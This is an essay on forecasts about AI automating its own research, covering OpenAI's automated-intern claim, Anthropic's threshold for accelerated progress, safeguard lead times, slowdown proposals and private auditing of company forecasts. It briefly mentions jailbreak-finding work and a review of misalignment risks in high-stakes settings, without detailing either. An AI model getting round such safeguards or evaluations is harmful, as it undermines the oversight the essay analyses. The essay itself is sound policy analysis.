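Employers who expect AI to replace workers can help make that happen by hiring fewer people. AI companies have even more control over the outcomes they forecast. A company that predicts it will build a certain system by a certain date gives its staff a target and investors a reason to fund the work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power in the years ahead at roughly $800 billion. That is about six times the $131 billion it had on hand when it filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic will have to pay the rest from future revenue or new investment, and both depend on its AI improving about as fast as it expects. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do the research that improves AI, and says Anthropic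 claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### An industry that built to its own forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry kept close to that pace for decades, and the trend became known as Moore's law.

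Each new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers at once. A company that makes machines for printing circuits has to start work years ahead, and it loses money if the other suppliers aren't ready in time. In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing a roadmap to help suppliers coordinate. It set out what each part of the process would have to achieve, and by when, for chips to keep improving at the same pace. It also marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that suppliers and researchers could direct their money to those. The roadmap became international in the late 1990s, and the last edition came out in 2016.

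The semiconductor roadmap is close to what MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity, because companies that used its forecasts made the industry develop more as forecast. But the companies also tried to beat the forecast dates. The 1994 edition forecast chips of the 130-nanometre generation for 2004, and the 1997, 1999 and 2001 editions moved the date to 2003, 2002 and 2001 respectively. Companies could infer from each published date what their rivals would probably have by then, which gave them a reason to get there sooner. The 1994 forecast was three years too late, even though the roadmap succeeded in coordinating investment.

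Nobody can tell how much the roadmap contributed to keeping Moore's law going. The trend had already held for more than 25 years when the roadmap appeared, although companies had been planning around the trend separately. The roadmap also couldn't keep the trend going once each new generation of chips became far more expensive to develop, and by 2016 only a handful of companies were still building the most advanced factories.

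Rival companies wrote the chip industry's roadmap together, and anyone with the right microscope could check whether a chip met it, whereas an AI company usually sets its own targets and measures its own progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, and can take on tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

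OpenAI wrote the definition of an intern, collected the data and decided that its system qualified. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system could meet it by completing nine in ten of the longer tasks or one in ten. It also doesn't limit how much help the system may get. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

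OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows the company's estimates of how many of the tasks researchers gave to agents were completed without human help, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
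| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents have probably improved, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed. Success depends heavily on the type of work. In October agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If agents always succeeded at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks by running each new model on a fixed set of tasks.

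The figures also depend on how success is judged. In September OpenAI explained that an AI classifier had judged the outcomes, and that it had left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a classifier can judge 80 tasks out of 100 and counts 37 successes, the reported rate is 46%. The true rate could be from 37% to 57%, depending on how many of the other 20 succeeded.

If the odds of success keep growing as they did from March to October, agents will complete about 92% of both kinds of task by March 2028. That still wouldn't show whether OpenAI had built an automated researcher, because people choose these tasks and a researcher would have to choose its own. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents did at OpenAI. In November, researchers there still criticised the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited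 people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anyone betting on whether OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 needs to know how the bet will be settled. Whether OpenAI announces one is easy to check, but OpenAI controls the answer. To test whether it has one, outsiders could agree in advance on a set of open research problems and compare the system's work with that of human researchers who had the same computing power.

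Comparing companies is harder still because they measure different things. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The 26% is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks researchers chose to hand over. A company that hands over only a tenth of its research to AI could have a 90% success rate while AI did 9% of the research.

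### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

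Anthropic and outside researchers described progress towards this threshold differently over about three months in 2026.

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Not met, but less confident than before |
| Early November | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that models from July had crossed the early-warning threshold |
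| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a second amendment | Met, because of what it expects from future models |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two entries can both be true, although they look contradictory. One is about a single model, and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows the company to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes.

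Anthropic also had reasons for its caution in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the risk report put the speed-up just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. That is too close to two to say with confidence which side the true figure is on. If the estimate is typically off by 0.3 in either direction, there is about a 46% chance the true figure is above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Crossing a threshold is a reason to take more care, but it doesn't mean the models are already dangerous.

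In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In May, METR had also published a review of Anthropic's February report, which found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

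Cotra's reading depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as it did on average from March 2024 to October 2025. But the policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained pace before AI helped much. Suppose a benchmark index rose by 10 points a year on average over the earlier period, rose by 12 a year during its best stretch, and now rises by 19 a year. Progress would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier pace. METR cautioned that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

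The wording of the threshold has also changed. The current version of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in August, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions went from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to check. But forecasters need to name the version they mean, because a forecast made in spring that Anthropic would cross its threshold by the end of the year now refers to a definition that no longer applies.

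### Dates, thresholds and lead time

A company can plan its safeguards around a date or around a measurement. A plan with a date, such as "finish by March 2028", is easy to budget for, and its deadline is unambiguous. But if progress speeds up, the safeguards may come too late. A plan with a threshold, such as "begin when research is going twice as fast", adjusts to the pace of progress. But someone has to measure that pace, and people can disagree about whether 1.97 counts as two. The company may also reach the threshold with too little time left to prepare.

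Suppose a company needs nine months to build safeguards that must be in place before its AI reaches a dangerous capability. At the old pace of progress, the capability is 24 months away. The last column shows how much progress the company makes in those nine months, measured in months at the old pace.

| Pace of progress from now on (old pace = 1) | Capability arrives in | Latest time to start on safeguards | Progress during the nine months |
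|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 24 months | In 15 months | 9 months |
| 2 throughout | 12 months | In 3 months | 18 months |
| 2, doubling every year | 9.1 months | Now | 23.6 months |

A company that planned around the old pace would start 15 months from now. If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles every year, the capability will have existed for almost six months by then.

The last column shows where to put a warning threshold. At the old pace, the company can wait to start building safeguards until it is nine months of progress away from the dangerous capability. If the pace keeps doubling, it has to start when it is almost two years of progress away, when its AI may not yet look dangerous. This is a good argument for Anthropic's rule that expected progress counts. A company that waits until its current models cross the line will start too late whenever its safeguards take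 longer to build than its next model.

Companies also have to forecast how long safeguards will take. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding *jailbreaks*, ways to trick a model past its safeguards, at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a deadline of 1 January 2027, a little over ten months later. The company had moderate confidence of meeting it, and reached the goal on 6 October, after seven and a half months. In the last row of the table, a company that took seven and a half months would finish in time, and one that took ten would be about a month late.

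Anthropic reached that goal by building an automated system, so AI can shorten work on safeguards as well as capabilities. But it can't shorten everything; outside reviewers, for example, need time to gather evidence. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date they were assessed for. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

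Companies can combine the two kinds of plan by starting work on safeguards on a fixed date or when a measurement reaches a set level, whichever comes first. Starting too early costs money, but starting too late means running a dangerous system without safeguards, so the date should come from the faster forecasts rather than the middle one.

### Warnings that are meant to fail

Some people at AI companies publish forecasts hoping that governments will prevent them from coming true. In a June 2026 post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems might come to build their own successors sooner than people expect. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*,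 in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared common safety standards. Pachocki also thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Kahn observes that Pachocki doesn't entirely resolve the conflict between these positions.

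In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. New laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter more as research got faster. If a company takes six months to build each generation of models, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about 40% longer. If AI cuts the six months to three, the same wait makes the cycle more than 80% longer. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year however fast research becomes, which limits the feedback that makes AI progress hard to forecast.

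The rule would need a definition of "much stronger", since a company could split one large advance into several small ones. A company could also move computing power to other work. In August OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, its most capable model at the time, because it might have had dangerous hacking abilities. The next week, computing power for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new rules free up. During a 90-day wait, a company could use its chips for experiments with its older models and start the next generation with better ideas.

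Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposal "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. The charge is plausible because large companies can afford assessments and resident inspectors more easily than small ones, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Small rivals that never train such a model wouldn't have to wait. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only above a high level of capability or spending.

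A forecaster can't take the proposal as a sign that Anthropic will slow down. Mowshowitz notes that in its prospectus the company agrees to host outside evaluators but wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August the company decided not to release a model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly. These positions are consistent, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. The warning can therefore prevent what it predicts only if it leads to a law or an agreement. If it leads to neither, investors may take the same warning as evidence that the technology works and invest more.

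These warnings, like the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, can be scored fairly if they include one forecast for a world with the slowdown, one for a world without it, and the probability of each world. For instance, Amodei could state how fast he expects Anthropic's models to improve in 2027 if Congress passes the waiting period and how fast if it doesn't.

### Scoring forecasts behind closed doors

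Even a precise forecast is hard to score if the company keeps the result secret. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that withholding the evidence made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for withholding it was that the details could help other developers go faster, which should matter to anyone who wants AI progress to slow down.

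Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of a different part of the risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing. But its reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, while the reviewers who saw more data in the autumn could publish less of what they saw.

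Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full evidence. That would inform lawmakers, but it wouldn't let the public score anything.

An outside auditor could score a company's forecasts in private and publish only how accurate they were. Anthropic already makes suitable forecasts, since the data it showed METR included predictions of how a future model would perform. Suppose that before training a model, the company gives an auditor a range for each of 20 benchmark scores and says each range has an 80% chance of containing the result. If only 11 results fall inside their ranges and the other nine are higher, the auditor can report that the company's ranges are too narrow and that it underestimates its own progress. Rivals would learn nothing about the model, and readers could judge how far to trust the company when it says a threshold is still some way off.

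The auditor would have to choose the benchmarks, because a company that knows which results will count can train its model towards them. The ranges would also need a score that penalises width, such as the interval score used for Covid-19 projections. Otherwise a company could make sure its forecasts were correct by giving very wide ranges.
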